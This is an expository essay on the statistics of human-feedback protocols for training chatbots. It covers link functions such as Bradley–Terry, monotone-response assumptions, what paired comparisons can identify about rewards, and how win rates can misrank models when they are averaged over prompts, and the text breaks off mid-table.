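# Feedback protocols that stay valid under any monotone human response

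## How answers become claims about values, and where the response function enters

Developers of chatbots and other generative AI systems ask people to judge the systems' outputs, and use the judgments to train the next version or to decide which of two versions is better. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a scoring model learns to predict people's judgments and a language model then learns to produce outputs that score well. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the method arose because success in many tasks is hard to define and measure, so designers struggle to write a formula that rewards it. People can usually still say which of two attempts they prefer.

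A feedback protocol consists of the outputs people see, the answers they give, and the calculation that turns those answers into a conclusion. The most common format is the paired comparison, in which a person picks one of two outputs. In a ranking, a person puts several outputs in order from best to worst. A tournament ranks outputs by their wins and losses in a series of paired comparisons. In a best-of-n choice, a person picks the best of n outputs, as users of image generators do when they select one picture out of several. Best-of-n sampling has a similar name but involves no human choice. A machine draws n outputs and returns the one that a scoring model ranks highest.

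Utility here means a number representing how good an output is by a person's own standards. Nobody observes utilities; a protocol records only answers, and the response function is the rule that turns utilities into those answers. Inferring utilities from answers therefore requires an assumption about the response function. Most analysts assume its exact shape. The alternative is to assume only that it is monotone, meaning that better outputs get better answers, and to work out which conclusions about utilities still follow.

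### From a click to a reward

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a chatbot produces two answers, A and B. A rater reads both and clicks on A. The rater may also have a view on how much better A is, which a graded scale can record. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version from early RLHF work. Developers commonly reduce such ratings to a binary signal before training, leaving only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

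The next ingredient is a reward model, usually a language model with an extra final layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. That number, the reward, serves as the estimate of utility. The reward model scores both answers, giving r(A) and r(B). So far the analyst has assumed only that one number per answer is enough. The logistic curve comes in at the following step, which sets the probability that the rater picks A:

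P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model (1952), where σ is the logistic curve. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If A and B start with equal rewards, the loss for a click on A is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 once A leads by 1, and to 0.13 once A leads by 2. Each click raises the chosen answer's reward and lowers the rejected one's, but the effect shrinks as the gap grows, at a rate set by the logistic curve.

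If 75 of a hundred answers about the same pair favor A, the loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.75, which makes the difference r(A) − r(B) equal to log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If 95 favor A, the difference is 2.94. The second difference is 2.7 times the first, but that ratio comes from the curve σ, because the answers provide only the counts 75 and 95.

Real preference datasets are much sparser. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that they typically hold a single comparison for any two answers to a prompt, which is too few to show how often people prefer one answer to the other. The reward model has to infer that frequency from comparisons of similar prompts and answers, using the same logistic formula. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and the zero point is arbitrary.

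If raters do not follow the logistic curve, the fit still returns rewards. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit returns the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, where closeness is an average over pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. When the curve is wrong, the fitted rewards can therefore depend on which pairs the protocol designer showed, and collecting more answers to the same mix of pairs does not fix this.

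### Link functions, and doubts about the logistic one

The response function for paired comparisons is called a link function, and it maps the difference between two answers' utilities to the probability that a person prefers the first answer. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, call a link F valid if it never decreases and if F(t) = 1 − F(−t). The second condition makes F(0) equal to one half and rules out a rater who favors whichever answer appears on the left.

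A particular link is usually explained by an assumption about noise. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a version in which each rater sees each answer's true utility plus a personal bias, and picks the answer with the higher total. The link is then the probability that the difference between the two biases does not overturn the true gap. Biases from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail) produce the logistic link and hence Bradley–Terry. Biases from a normal distribution produce the cumulative normal curve, which gives the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced in 1927. After rescaling, the two curves are hard to tell apart in the middle but differ in the tails, where one answer nearly always wins.

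In that story every rater is consistent, and the randomness comes from which rater gets the question. The same formula can also describe one person who wavers. Si (2026) observes in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that a 60% share for A could mean that everyone picks A with probability 0.6, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. These are very different facts about what people value.

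The choice of link matters because knowing which output is better (ordinal information) is different from knowing how much better it is (cardinal information). Whitfill and Slocum give a demanding test for cardinal information. If one improvement is worth 5 and another is worth 1, the first must be worth exactly five of the second. Numbers that pass this test keep their meaning under a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive constant and adds a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and leaves ratios of differences unchanged. People use Bradley–Terry rewards as if they were cardinal in this sense, although the raters only said which answer was better.

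Shah and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1959 in which fixed curves like the logistic fit people's choices badly. They quote Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), who found every curve they tried "soundly rejected by our data" while a weaker transitivity condition, class (b) below, "usually survives scrutiny". None of these experiments involved people comparing long chatbot answers, so the finding applies to such comparisons only by analogy. Still, nobody chose the logistic curve because raters' biases had been found to follow a Gumbel distribution. Sun and colleagues attribute its popularity over the normal curve to better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

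Whitfill and Slocum also object that win rates can fail to reflect how important an improvement is. An answer that differs from its rival only in lacking an obvious spelling mistake will win nearly 100% of the time, and so will an answer that gives accurate health information where its rival gives dangerous advice. Bradley–Terry therefore treats the two improvements as equally important. This is a good objection, and it applies beyond the logistic link, because any link that flattens out near 100% will turn a large gap and an enormous one into almost the same frequency.

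Their other argument is weaker. They asked raters how much money an improvement was worth to them, and found that the amounts cluster more tightly than they would under a logistic distribution. But Bradley–Terry only specifies how a given utility gap turns into a choice probability, not how gaps are distributed across a dataset.

Sources differ on how much harm a wrong link does. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, says that it can bias the inferred rewards and misalign the model trained on them. *Sign-SZPO* (2025), which also studies learning with an unknown link, describes the possible loss of performance as "non-negligible". Lambert, however, calls the logistic form a useful approximation that often works well in practice. For some purposes the link's shape hardly matters. Sun and colleagues stress that in best-of-n sampling, a reward model that ranks the candidates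 correctly picks the best candidate, however distorted its scale.

### What "any monotone response" can mean

A monotone response never gives a lower answer to a higher utility, or to a larger difference in utility. The phrase "any monotone response" therefore does not specify which quantity must be monotone in which other quantity. For paired comparisons, it has three main readings, each weaker than the one before.

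**(a) One unknown link for all pairs.** The analyst keeps the formula P(A over B) = F(u(A) − u(B)), where u is utility, and leaves only the shape of the link F unspecified. Kallus works with a model of this kind, in which F may be any cumulative distribution function. Economists and psychologists call such models Fechnerian, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner. Using one link for all pairs is a demanding assumption, because a gap between two poems and an equal gap between two pieces of medical advice must split the raters in the same proportion. Under this assumption, if A beats B more often than C beats D, then A's lead over B is larger than C's lead over D. A useful class of links must also require F to rise at zero. Otherwise it would include the link of a rater who flips a coin every time, which never decreases but equals one half everywhere.

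**(b) Strong stochastic transitivity.** This condition requires that if A is at least as good as B, then A beats every third item at least as often as B does. Si notes that when every pair has a known choice probability, this amounts to writing the probability as F(u(A), u(B)), where F rises in the first utility and falls in the second. The probability no longer has to depend only on the difference u(A) − u(B), so a utility gap of 1 between two excellent answers may produce a closer split than the same gap between two poor ones.

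Shah and colleagues give an example that satisfies (b) but that no single link can fit. Four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometers per liter, and comfort declines in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 in 6/8 of choices, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5/8. Under (a), the gap between cars 1 and 2 must then exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4. Car 1 should therefore beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but car 1 beats car 3 in only 7/8 of choices, while car 2 beats car 4 in 8/8. A rater who rejects any answer with a glaring factual error and judges the rest by style could easily produce the same pattern.

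**(c) A link that may change from pair to pair.** Some comparisons are harder than others. For example, laptops that differ in operating system, speed and storage are harder to compare than laptops that differ only in color. Si writes this as P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B))/c(A,B)), where c(A,B) is the difficulty of comparing A and B. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Under (b) this is impossible, because A should beat C at least as often as B does. Under (c) it means that A and C are harder to compare than the other two pairs. But because c can stretch or shrink any gap, a frequency shows only which option has higher utility, and 51% shows as much as 99%. An intermediate class requires difficulties to behave like distances, so if A is easy to compare with B, and B with C, then A and C cannot be arbitrarily hard to compare.

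All three readings describe a single response function, but pooled answers from several people may not have one. For example, three perfectly consistent raters might rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Together they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. The pooled answers therefore violate (c), the weakest reading, although each rater satisfies (a), the strongest.

When a person rates one output at a time, the natural monotone assumption is that the score equals g(u), where u is the output's utility and g is an unknown function that never decreases. A link is applied to the difference between two utilities, but g is applied to each utility before any subtraction, so a larger difference in scores need not mean a larger difference in utility. For example, on one of Lambert's sample scales, 3 stands for an acceptable answer, 4 for a correct and useful one, and 5 for a notably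 helpful one. The step from 3 to 4 need not represent the same difference in utility as the step from 4 to 5.

The two distortions can also occur together. If a person first transforms each utility u by a strictly increasing function g and then compares the results through a single link, the answers satisfy (a) exactly for the transformed utilities g(u), but only (b) for the original ones. Whether (a) holds therefore depends on which scale of value the analyst cares about.

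### When a conclusion is valid over a class

A conclusion is valid over a class of response functions if it holds in every model that fits the data, where a model is a set of utilities together with a response function from the class. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper on noisy choices, defines prediction similarly: data predict the outcome of an unobserved choice, within a class of models, if every model in the class that fits the data gives that outcome the same probability. Fitting the data here means matching the true choice frequencies, as if answers were unlimited, so sampling error is a separate problem.

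Suppose a person chooses A over C 99% of the time, B over C 60%, and D over E 75%, and never compares A with B.

| Conclusion | Bradley–Terry | (a) one unknown link | (b) strong stochastic transitivity | (c) pair-specific links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are both better than C | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| A is better than B | valid | valid | valid | not valid |
| A's lead over C is larger than D's lead over E | valid | valid | not valid | not valid |
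| A's lead over C is 11.3 times B's lead over C | valid | not valid | not valid | not valid |

The second row holds under (b) because, if B were at least as good as A, B would beat C at least as often as A does. The inference fails under (c) because B may be better than A but harder to compare with C. The figure in the last row comes from the logistic curve. For the same frequencies, the Thurstone model gives a ratio of 9.2 and a linear link gives 4.9. All three links are monotone and fit perfectly.

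A parametric protocol assumes a link of known shape and can support the conclusion in the table's last row if that shape is correct. A monotone-robust protocol supports only conclusions that hold for every response function in a stated class of monotone functions. The class has to be stated because "valid under any monotone response" could mean (a) or (c), and two of the table's four conclusions hold under (a) but fail under (c).

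## What one person's answers can identify

A protocol designer can work out which conclusions the answers could never establish before asking anyone a question. For each conclusion the protocol should deliver, the designer checks whether two possible people could give exactly the same answers even though the conclusion is true of one and false of the other. If so, more answers of the same kind will never determine whether the conclusion is true. Otherwise, the data identify the conclusion, which means that unlimited answers would determine it.

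*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) turns this check into a definition. Let R be a person's reward function, f(R) the data that unlimited answers from this person would produce, and g(R) whatever the designer wants to compute. The data are sufficient if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). Designers often need much less than R. If they only want the best behavior, many different reward functions can fit the data without causing a problem, as long as the same behavior is best under all of them.

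A monotone-robust protocol has to pass a harder version of the check, because the two people may also differ in their response functions. Suppose we want to conclude that A's utility lead over C is three times B's lead over C. One person has utilities of 3, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and a logistic response function. She picks B over C 73% of the time, A over B 88%, and A over C 95%. Another person has utilities of 9, 1 and 0, and a response function that equals 0.73 at a gap of 1, 0.88 at a gap of 8, and 0.95 at a gap of 9. This function is also monotone, and it gives the same choice rates. The ratio is 3 for the first person and 9 for the second, so these three comparisons cannot establish it. Both people rank A, B and C in the same order, and for both, A's lead over B is larger than B's lead over C.

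### Noiseless choices fix only the order

A person who always picks the output with the higher utility makes the same choices whether her utilities for three outputs are 0, 1 and 10 or 0, 9 and 10. Applying any single strictly increasing function to all her utilities leaves every choice unchanged. Her choices therefore reveal only the order of her utilities, and repeating a question produces the same answer.

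Knowing the order of the outputs is enough to choose the best one, but not to choose between gambles. Suppose one system always produces the middle output, while another produces the best output half the time and the worst output otherwise. If the worst, middle and best outputs have utilities of 0, 1 and 10, the gamble averages 5 and is better than the sure 1. If the utilities are 0, 9 and 10, the order is the same and the gamble still averages 5, but it is worse than the sure 9. Comparing two chatbots that each sometimes give good answers and sometimes bad ones is also a choice between gambles. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study are enough to compute an optimal policy (a rule for choosing what to do in each situation). Noiseless comparisons are an exception because they give only the order, which is not enough when actions have random consequences.

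Even the order can be hard to learn if the set of possible outputs is infinite. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives the example of a person who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones and answers questions about pairs of fractions between 0 and 1. Her preference is continuous, roughly meaning that it has no sudden jumps. Given all her infinitely many answers, an analyst can infer that she does not prefer 0 to 1. But after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference still fits them all and ranks 0 above 1. An analyst who keeps choosing preferences that fit the data could even converge on the conclusion that she is indifferent between all the numbers.

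As a remedy, Chambers and colleagues propose assuming that the person respects some objective ordering, such as more money being better than less. Under suitable conditions, every preference that fits the data then converges to the true one. Some carefully selected sequence of fitted utility functions also converges, but an arbitrary one may not. Chatbot answers rarely have an objective ordering. If a person has compared every pair among fifty answers, her comparisons determine the ranking of those fifty, but extending it to answers she never saw depends on what the analyst assumes about similar answers.

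### Rewards for tasks with many steps

So far each output has had a single utility. Skalse and colleagues study tasks with many steps, in which the reward function assigns a number to each step. A trajectory is a complete course of behavior, and its value is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. A person compares either complete trajectories or fragments of them. The results below assume unlimited answers and ignore steps that can never occur.

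| What the person compares | How the person answers | What the answers leave undetermined about the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Logistic noise of known steepness | Nothing |
| Complete trajectories | Logistic noise of known steepness | Potential shaping |
| Fragments | No noise | At least a positive multiple; at most any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
| Complete trajectories | No noise | At least potential shaping and a positive multiple |
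| Lotteries over complete trajectories | No noise | Potential shaping and a positive multiple |

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The amount added on arriving in s′ cancels against the amount subtracted on leaving it one step later, so over a complete trajectory only the subtraction for the starting situation remains. If Φ has the same value k in every possible starting situation, all complete trajectories lose the same k and every comparison between them comes out as before. Someone who compares only complete chatbot answers therefore gives no direct information about which sentence deserves the credit. Comparisons of fragments can give this information, because a fragment can end after the amount for a situation is added and before it is subtracted.

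The range in the table's third row shows that noiseless choices can sometimes carry cardinal information. In some environments, the order of fragments fixes the rewards up to a positive multiple, even though the person never makes a mistake and never states an amount. This works because the analyst knows that a fragment's value is the discounted sum of its parts. A person who prefers one step to two others in a row has compared one reward with the discounted sum of two others. In other environments, the available fragments don't constrain the rewards this way, and the answers fix only the rewards' order and which of them are positive, zero or negative.

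Lotteries work in a similar way, with known probabilities in place of known sums. If a person ranks lotteries by average utility, she prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between x and y exactly when u(w) + u(z) is greater than u(x) + u(y). Rearranging gives u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z), which compares two differences. Enough such comparisons fix u up to a positive affine transformation, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s.

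Baccelli and Mongin (2016) point out that lottery choices still only order the lotteries, so any increasing function of average utility represents them equally well. The utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation only among representations that take the form of an average, a property they call being "relatively cardinal". This property does not settle whether differences in utility measure how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, which economists debated for years after the Second World War.

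### Why inconsistent answers can be more informative

In Skalse and colleagues' table of results, noisy comparisons leave less undetermined than noiseless ones, even though noise usually destroys information. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better output 100% of the time, whether the gap in quality is tiny or enormous. But if someone makes more mistakes when the gap is small, how often they pick the better output varies with the size of the gap.

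A rater's choice frequencies can show more than the order of the outputs only if her noise depends on the gap between them. A rater might pick the worse output 10% of the time, however large the difference. Her link function never decreases and is the same for every pair, but all her frequencies are 90% or 10%, so they show only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that logistic noise carries cardinal information that many other kinds of noise lack, and that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

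That warning is right about recovering the exact rewards. It would be too pessimistic about recovering them up to scale, for which the logistic shape is unnecessary. Suppose all pairs share one link, as in reading (a) of "any monotone response", and that this link is strictly increasing, so that a larger gap always produces a higher frequency. Then

P(w over x) ≥ P(y over z) exactly when u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

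The order of the win probabilities gives the order of the utility gaps, whatever the shape of the link. If the link can have flat stretches, a strictly higher probability still implies a strictly larger gap, but equal probabilities no longer imply equal gaps. The most common example is two pairs that both have a win probability of 100%.

This argument requires one person's choice probabilities, and people do give different answers to the same question at different times. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment in which Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. A significant share of the answers changed from day to day, even though participants could report indifference. But three repetitions are far too few to distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.7, and a person who sees the same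 question fifty times will start to remember her answers. In practice, analysts estimate the probabilities from similar questions or similar people, and both methods require further assumptions.

Further evidence against a single shared link is that people hardly ever choose a transparently worse option, which Ryan calls a major limitation of such models. Nearly everyone offered a 50% or a 51% chance of $10 will take the 51% chance. The difference in utility is tiny, but under a shared link the near-unanimous choice would imply a very large gap. The earlier example of two answers that differ only in a spelling mistake raises the same problem. A designer who wants to order gaps should therefore keep near-duplicates out of the comparison, or use them only as evidence about which answer is better.

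### Three outputs and three links

Suppose a person picks a over b with probability 0.6 and b over c with probability 0.9. If both probabilities come from the same strictly increasing link, the gap between b and c is larger than the gap between a and b, whatever that link is. The analyst has to invert a particular link to find out how much larger.

The logistic link turns a probability p into a gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.405 for 0.6 and 2.197 for 0.9. The normal link gives 0.253 and 1.282. A linear link, which sets the probability to one half plus the gap, up to a maximum of 1, gives 0.1 and 0.4. The gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps, so each link also predicts how often the person will pick a over c.

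| Link | Gap b–c divided by gap a–b | Predicted P(a over c) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 5.4 | 0.931 |
| Normal | 5.1 | 0.938 |
| Linear | 4.0 | 1.000 |

All three links fit the original two probabilities perfectly, so telling them apart takes a third measurement. The linear link is easy to reject because it predicts that nobody with these utilities ever picks c over a. If the logistic link is correct, fifty independent answers have a 97% chance of including at least one such pick. The logistic and normal links are much harder to tell apart because their predictions differ by only 0.0066. That difference reaches twice the standard error only after nearly 6,000 answers to this one question.

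An analyst can also reject a particular link without finding the ratio. Suppose P(a over c) turns out to be 0.931, as the logistic link predicts. An analyst who allows any shared link can still set the gap between a and b to 1 and the gap between b and c to either 2 or 50, because an increasing curve passes through the three points in both cases. From these three outputs, the analyst can conclude only that the ratio exceeds 1.

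Comparisons with more outputs narrow down the ratio of the gap between b and c to the gap between a and b. The designer can search a large pool for an output d₁ that b beats 60% of the time, then for an output d₂ that d₁ beats 60% of the time, and so on. Since a also beats b 60% of the time, each step is as large as the gap between a and b under any strictly increasing shared link. The designer can then measure the ratio by counting how many steps fit between b and c, without using a formula for the link. If the true link is logistic, d₅ still beats c 54% of the time and d₆ loses to c more often than it wins, so the ratio is between 5 and 6. If the true link is linear, d₄ ties with c, so the ratio is 4.

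To get a more precise ratio, the designer can use smaller steps, such as pairs that split 55 to 45, and count how many fit into each of the two gaps. This is hard in practice because the designer has to find outputs with the right frequencies and measure each frequency accurately, and errors build up along the chain. The cardinal information comes from the shared link, which makes equal frequencies mean equal gaps, so the designer can measure a larger gap by counting the equal steps within it.

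### From ordered gaps to a scale

Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) gives general conditions for such a scale to exist. His theorem starts from the choice probabilities alone and, in Ryan's statement of it, uses two conditions.

The quadruple condition requires that P(a over b) ≥ P(a′ over b′) exactly when P(a over a′) ≥ P(b over b′). It comes from rearranging u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(a′) − u(b′) into u(a) − u(a′) ≥ u(b) − u(b′). Choices among the four cars discussed earlier violate it, because car 1 beats car 2 more often than car 3 beats car 4, but beats car 3 less often than car 2 beats car 4.

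The solvability condition requires the set of items to have no gaps. For example, if a beats b with probability at least 0.8 and beats c with probability at most 0.6, for every probability between 0.6 and 0.8 there must be an item that a beats with exactly that probability. These intermediate items are needed to build a measurement scale.

Debreu proved that if both conditions hold, there is a utility function whose differences put the choice probabilities in order. Dana Scott showed in 1964 that the quadruple condition is not enough by itself, because a small set of items can satisfy it and still have no such utility function. Strong stochastic transitivity (reading (b)) cannot replace it either. Ryan constructs a person whose probability of picking the higher-utility item rises with the utility gap until it reaches 3/4, then stays there. Suppose her utilities for a, b and c are 0.9, 0.8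 and 0.25. She picks a over b 55% of the time, and picks a over c and b over c 75% of the time each. Strong stochastic transitivity holds, because she picks a over c at least as often as she picks a over b or b over c. But no strictly increasing link can fit these answers, because she would have to pick a over c more often than b over c.

Debreu's theorem is about whether a suitable utility function exists. A protocol designer usually assumes that one does and wants to know whether a different one could explain the same answers. Kallus answers this for prompts and outputs in his Theorem 3. His argument starts with the true utility function u and a rival v that fits all the choice probabilities with some other monotone link.

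1. The true link is strictly increasing over the relevant range, so each probability corresponds to exactly one gap in u. The rival fits the same probabilities, so every gap in u must be a function of the corresponding gap in v. Call this function m. It never decreases.
2. Take three outputs for the same prompt, and let s be the gap in v between the first and second, and t the gap between the second and third. The gap between the first and third is s + t.
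3. Gaps in u also add up, so m(s) + m(t) = m(s + t).

The last line is Cauchy's functional equation, which rules out most choices of m. For example, m(t) = t³ fails because m(1) + m(1) = 2 but m(2) = 8. The equation requires m(2s) to be twice m(s), m(s/2) to be half of m(s), and likewise m(qs) = q·m(s) for every fraction q. Because m never decreases, its values at the fractions determine its values everywhere else. The only solutions are therefore m(t) = at for a constant a ≥ 0, and a is positive unless the person is indifferent between all outputs.

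The rival's gaps are therefore the true gaps in different units, so u(x, y) = a·v(x, y) + b(x) for every prompt x and output y, where a is the same for all prompts but b(x) can differ between them. This means the answers show whether an improvement to a medical reply is larger than an improvement to a poem, but not whether the best reply to a medical question is better than the best poem.

The proof requires that, for every gap s within the range of the data and every sufficiently small gap t, some prompt has a triple of outputs with successive gaps s and t, and that the protocol could show all three pairs. Larger values of t can then be divided into small gaps. If each prompt has only two fixed outputs, there are no such triples, and it follows only that m(−t) = −m(t). A designer can avoid this by drawing two outputs at random for every comparison, so that any pair might come up. With a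 finite collection of outputs, the available triples are limited, and the data bound the ratios of gaps but do not determine them exactly.

Kallus mentions another route that does not use triples. If the analyst already knows the distribution of the gaps across the dataset, apart from their scale, knowing their order is enough. The analyst matches the largest observed frequency to the largest gap in the known distribution, the median to the median, and so on. Most designers would be replacing one unsupported assumption with another, because it is hard to see how anyone would know this distribution for chatbot answers before measuring the utilities.

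Baccelli and Mongin's qualification about lotteries applies here too. The scale is unique only among representations in which the link acts on differences. Suppose the utilities of three outputs are 0, 1 and 1.5, so the lower gap is twice the upper one. Replacing each utility u with e^u gives 1, 2.72 and 4.48. The same answers fit this new scale equally well if people respond to ratios instead of differences, but the lower gap is now 1.72 and the upper one 1.76, so the upper gap is larger. No paired comparison between sure outputs can show which scale is right.

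Questions about lotteries can provide a check. Building on work by Dagsvik (2008), Ryan gives conditions under which the averages of a single utility function rank lotteries and its differences order the choice probabilities. The main condition applies when the experimenter mixes both options in a pair with the same third lottery, for instance by giving each a 50% chance of being replaced by it. This should halve every utility gap, so if one pair was at least as lopsided as another before the mixing, it must still be so afterwards. Given this condition and solvability, strong stochastic transitivity can replace the stronger quadruple condition. If a person's answers met these conditions, the designer would have two independent reasons to use the same scale.

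### When every pair may have its own link

The econometrician Charles Manski studied a much weaker assumption in 1975 and 1985. As Kallus presents it, the noise can have a different distribution in each comparison, as long as its median is zero. The link can then differ from pair to pair, provided it equals one half when the two utilities are equal. This allows almost exactly the same freedom as reading (c).

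As under reading (c), the answers identify only the sign of each gap. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the analyst learns only that a is better than b and b is better than c. A shared link or strong stochastic transitivity would require P(a over c) to be at least 0.9, but Manski's assumption requires only that it exceed one half. Noisy answers are then no more informative than noiseless ones, and the analyst needs more repetitions to learn each sign from them.

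An analyst who knows enough about the form of the utility function can still draw cardinal conclusions. Suppose utility is accuracy plus w times brevity, where both features are measurable and w is unknown. If a person chooses one extra point of accuracy as often as two extra points of brevity, then w must be 0.5. This inference uses only the point at which the person's majority choice flips. Econometricians have used this approach for decades, and for linear utilities it identifies the weights up to a common scale.

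The identification result for linear utilities does not extend to flexible reward models. A neural network can raise or lower the rewards of a few outputs without changing the sign of any difference, and the data cannot rule out such changes. Kallus therefore doubts that signs can identify much more than linear utilities. A designer who wants to know how large the differences in reward are has to restrict either how people answer, by assuming a shared link, or what they value, by assuming a linear utility. Linearity is easier to defend than a shared link when the outputs differ in only a few measurable ways, but it is hard to believe for free-form text.

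### Which conclusions survive

A designer often wants to draw a conclusion about an average, such as which of two chatbots is better for a person over all her prompts. Suppose the person uses three prompts equally often. She prefers the new chatbot's answer with probability 0.95 on one prompt, and the old chatbot's answer with probability 0.8 on each of the other two. Under the logistic link, the new chatbot gains 2.94 on the first prompt and loses a total of 2.77 on the others, so it is better on average. Under the normal link, it gains 1.64 and loses 1.68, so it is worse. Knowing the order of the gaps isn't enough to decide between these results, because the average depends on whether one gap is larger than the sum of the other two. With a shared link and enough intermediate outputs, the designer could measure the gaps in equal steps and compare them. Under weaker assumptions, the conclusion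 about the average is certain only if one chatbot is at least as good on every prompt.

The table below applies to one person with stable utilities and unlimited answers about every relevant pair. Shared links are strictly increasing and the same for all prompts. A nested gap lies inside another gap. If a is better than b and b is better than c, the gap between b and c is nested in the gap between a and c, so it must be smaller, whatever the link.

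| Conclusion | Noiseless choices | Manski's median assumption, or (c) pair-specific links | (b) Strong stochastic transitivity | (a) One unknown shared link | Known shared link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best item | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Full order | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of gaps | nested gaps only | nested gaps only | nested gaps only | yes | yes |
| Ratio of gaps | no | no | no | with a rich set of items; otherwise only bounds | yes |
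| Higher average over prompts | only if one side is at least as good on every prompt | only if one side is at least as good on every prompt | only if one side is at least as good on every prompt | with a rich set of items; otherwise only in some cases | yes |

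## When values must be averaged over prompts, outcomes or people

A developer choosing between two chatbots rarely finds that one of them gives the better answer to every prompt. Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's by 1 unit of utility on two thirds of prompts and worse by 10 on the rest. Averaged over all prompts, A trails B by 2.67, so B is the better model. But a rater who never makes a mistake prefers A's answer on two thirds of the prompts. If the rater sometimes errs, A's expected win rate depends on the link:

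| Link (x is A's lead in utility) | A's chance when it leads by 1 | A's chance when it trails by 10 | A's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Logistic, σ(1.2x) | 76.9% | almost 0% | 51.2% |
| Logistic, σ(x) | 73.1% | almost 0% | 48.7% |
| Linear, 1/2 + x/20 | 55% | 0% | 36.7% |

All four links are monotone, but two put A ahead and two put B ahead. The logistic links differ only in steepness, so making raters slightly more consistent reverses the ranking. The linear link always ranks A and B correctly here, because its win rate is one half plus the average lead divided by 20. The other links flatten out, so a loss of 10 lowers A's win rate hardly more than a loss of 5 would.

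The same arithmetic applies to outcomes and to people. A might answer a single prompt slightly better than B on two thirds of its attempts and disastrously on the others. Or two thirds of users might prefer A by 1 while the rest prefer B by 10.

### Two prompts are enough

Whitfill and Slocum use a case with only two prompts to prove that, when raters make no mistakes, no algorithm can always find the best available model from their comparisons, however many it receives.

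1. Suppose the developer can train only two models, M and N, which give identical answers except on two equally common prompts. M's answer is better on the first prompt, and N's is better on the second.
2. Imagine two possible developers who agree about which of any two answers to a prompt is better. One thinks M's lead on the first prompt is worth 10 and N's lead on the second is worth 1. The other thinks the leads are worth 1 and 10. The one should choose M and the other should choose N.
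3. Both developers would give the same label to every comparison, so their datasets are identical. Any algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

Tossing a coin does not help, since each developer would then get the wrong model half the time. Whitfill and Slocum treat the values as those of a single developer, so the problem does not come from disagreement between people.

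The proof depends on which models are available. If the developer could also train a model that gives M's answer to the first prompt and N's answer to the second, both developers would choose it, and knowing the order of the answers would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum therefore tested whether training involves trade-offs between prompts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and tracked the loss on 100 comparisons held out of the training data. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. DPO therefore does worse on some prompts while improving on others, but the experiment does not establish whether a better training method could have avoided this.

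They also show that two reward functions rank all models identically exactly when one equals the other multiplied by a single positive constant, plus a shift that may differ between prompts. The shifts don't affect the ranking because every model answers every prompt, so each shift adds the same amount to every model's total. The developer therefore needs a common scale for reward gaps on different prompts, which noiseless comparisons don't provide.

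### Models that cannot treat every query separately

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) studies how much utility a developer can lose this way. In their account, a pretrained language model already has a set of strategies, such as answering a math question directly or checking every step. It converts each query into an internal representation and chooses a strategy based on that representation, possibly at random. Further training changes only the choice of strategy for each representation. Because there are far more queries than representations, the model has to treat many different queries alike.

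Their warm-up example has three queries, three strategies, and a model that cannot tell the queries apart. Here it is with illustrative numbers and names:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lookup | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

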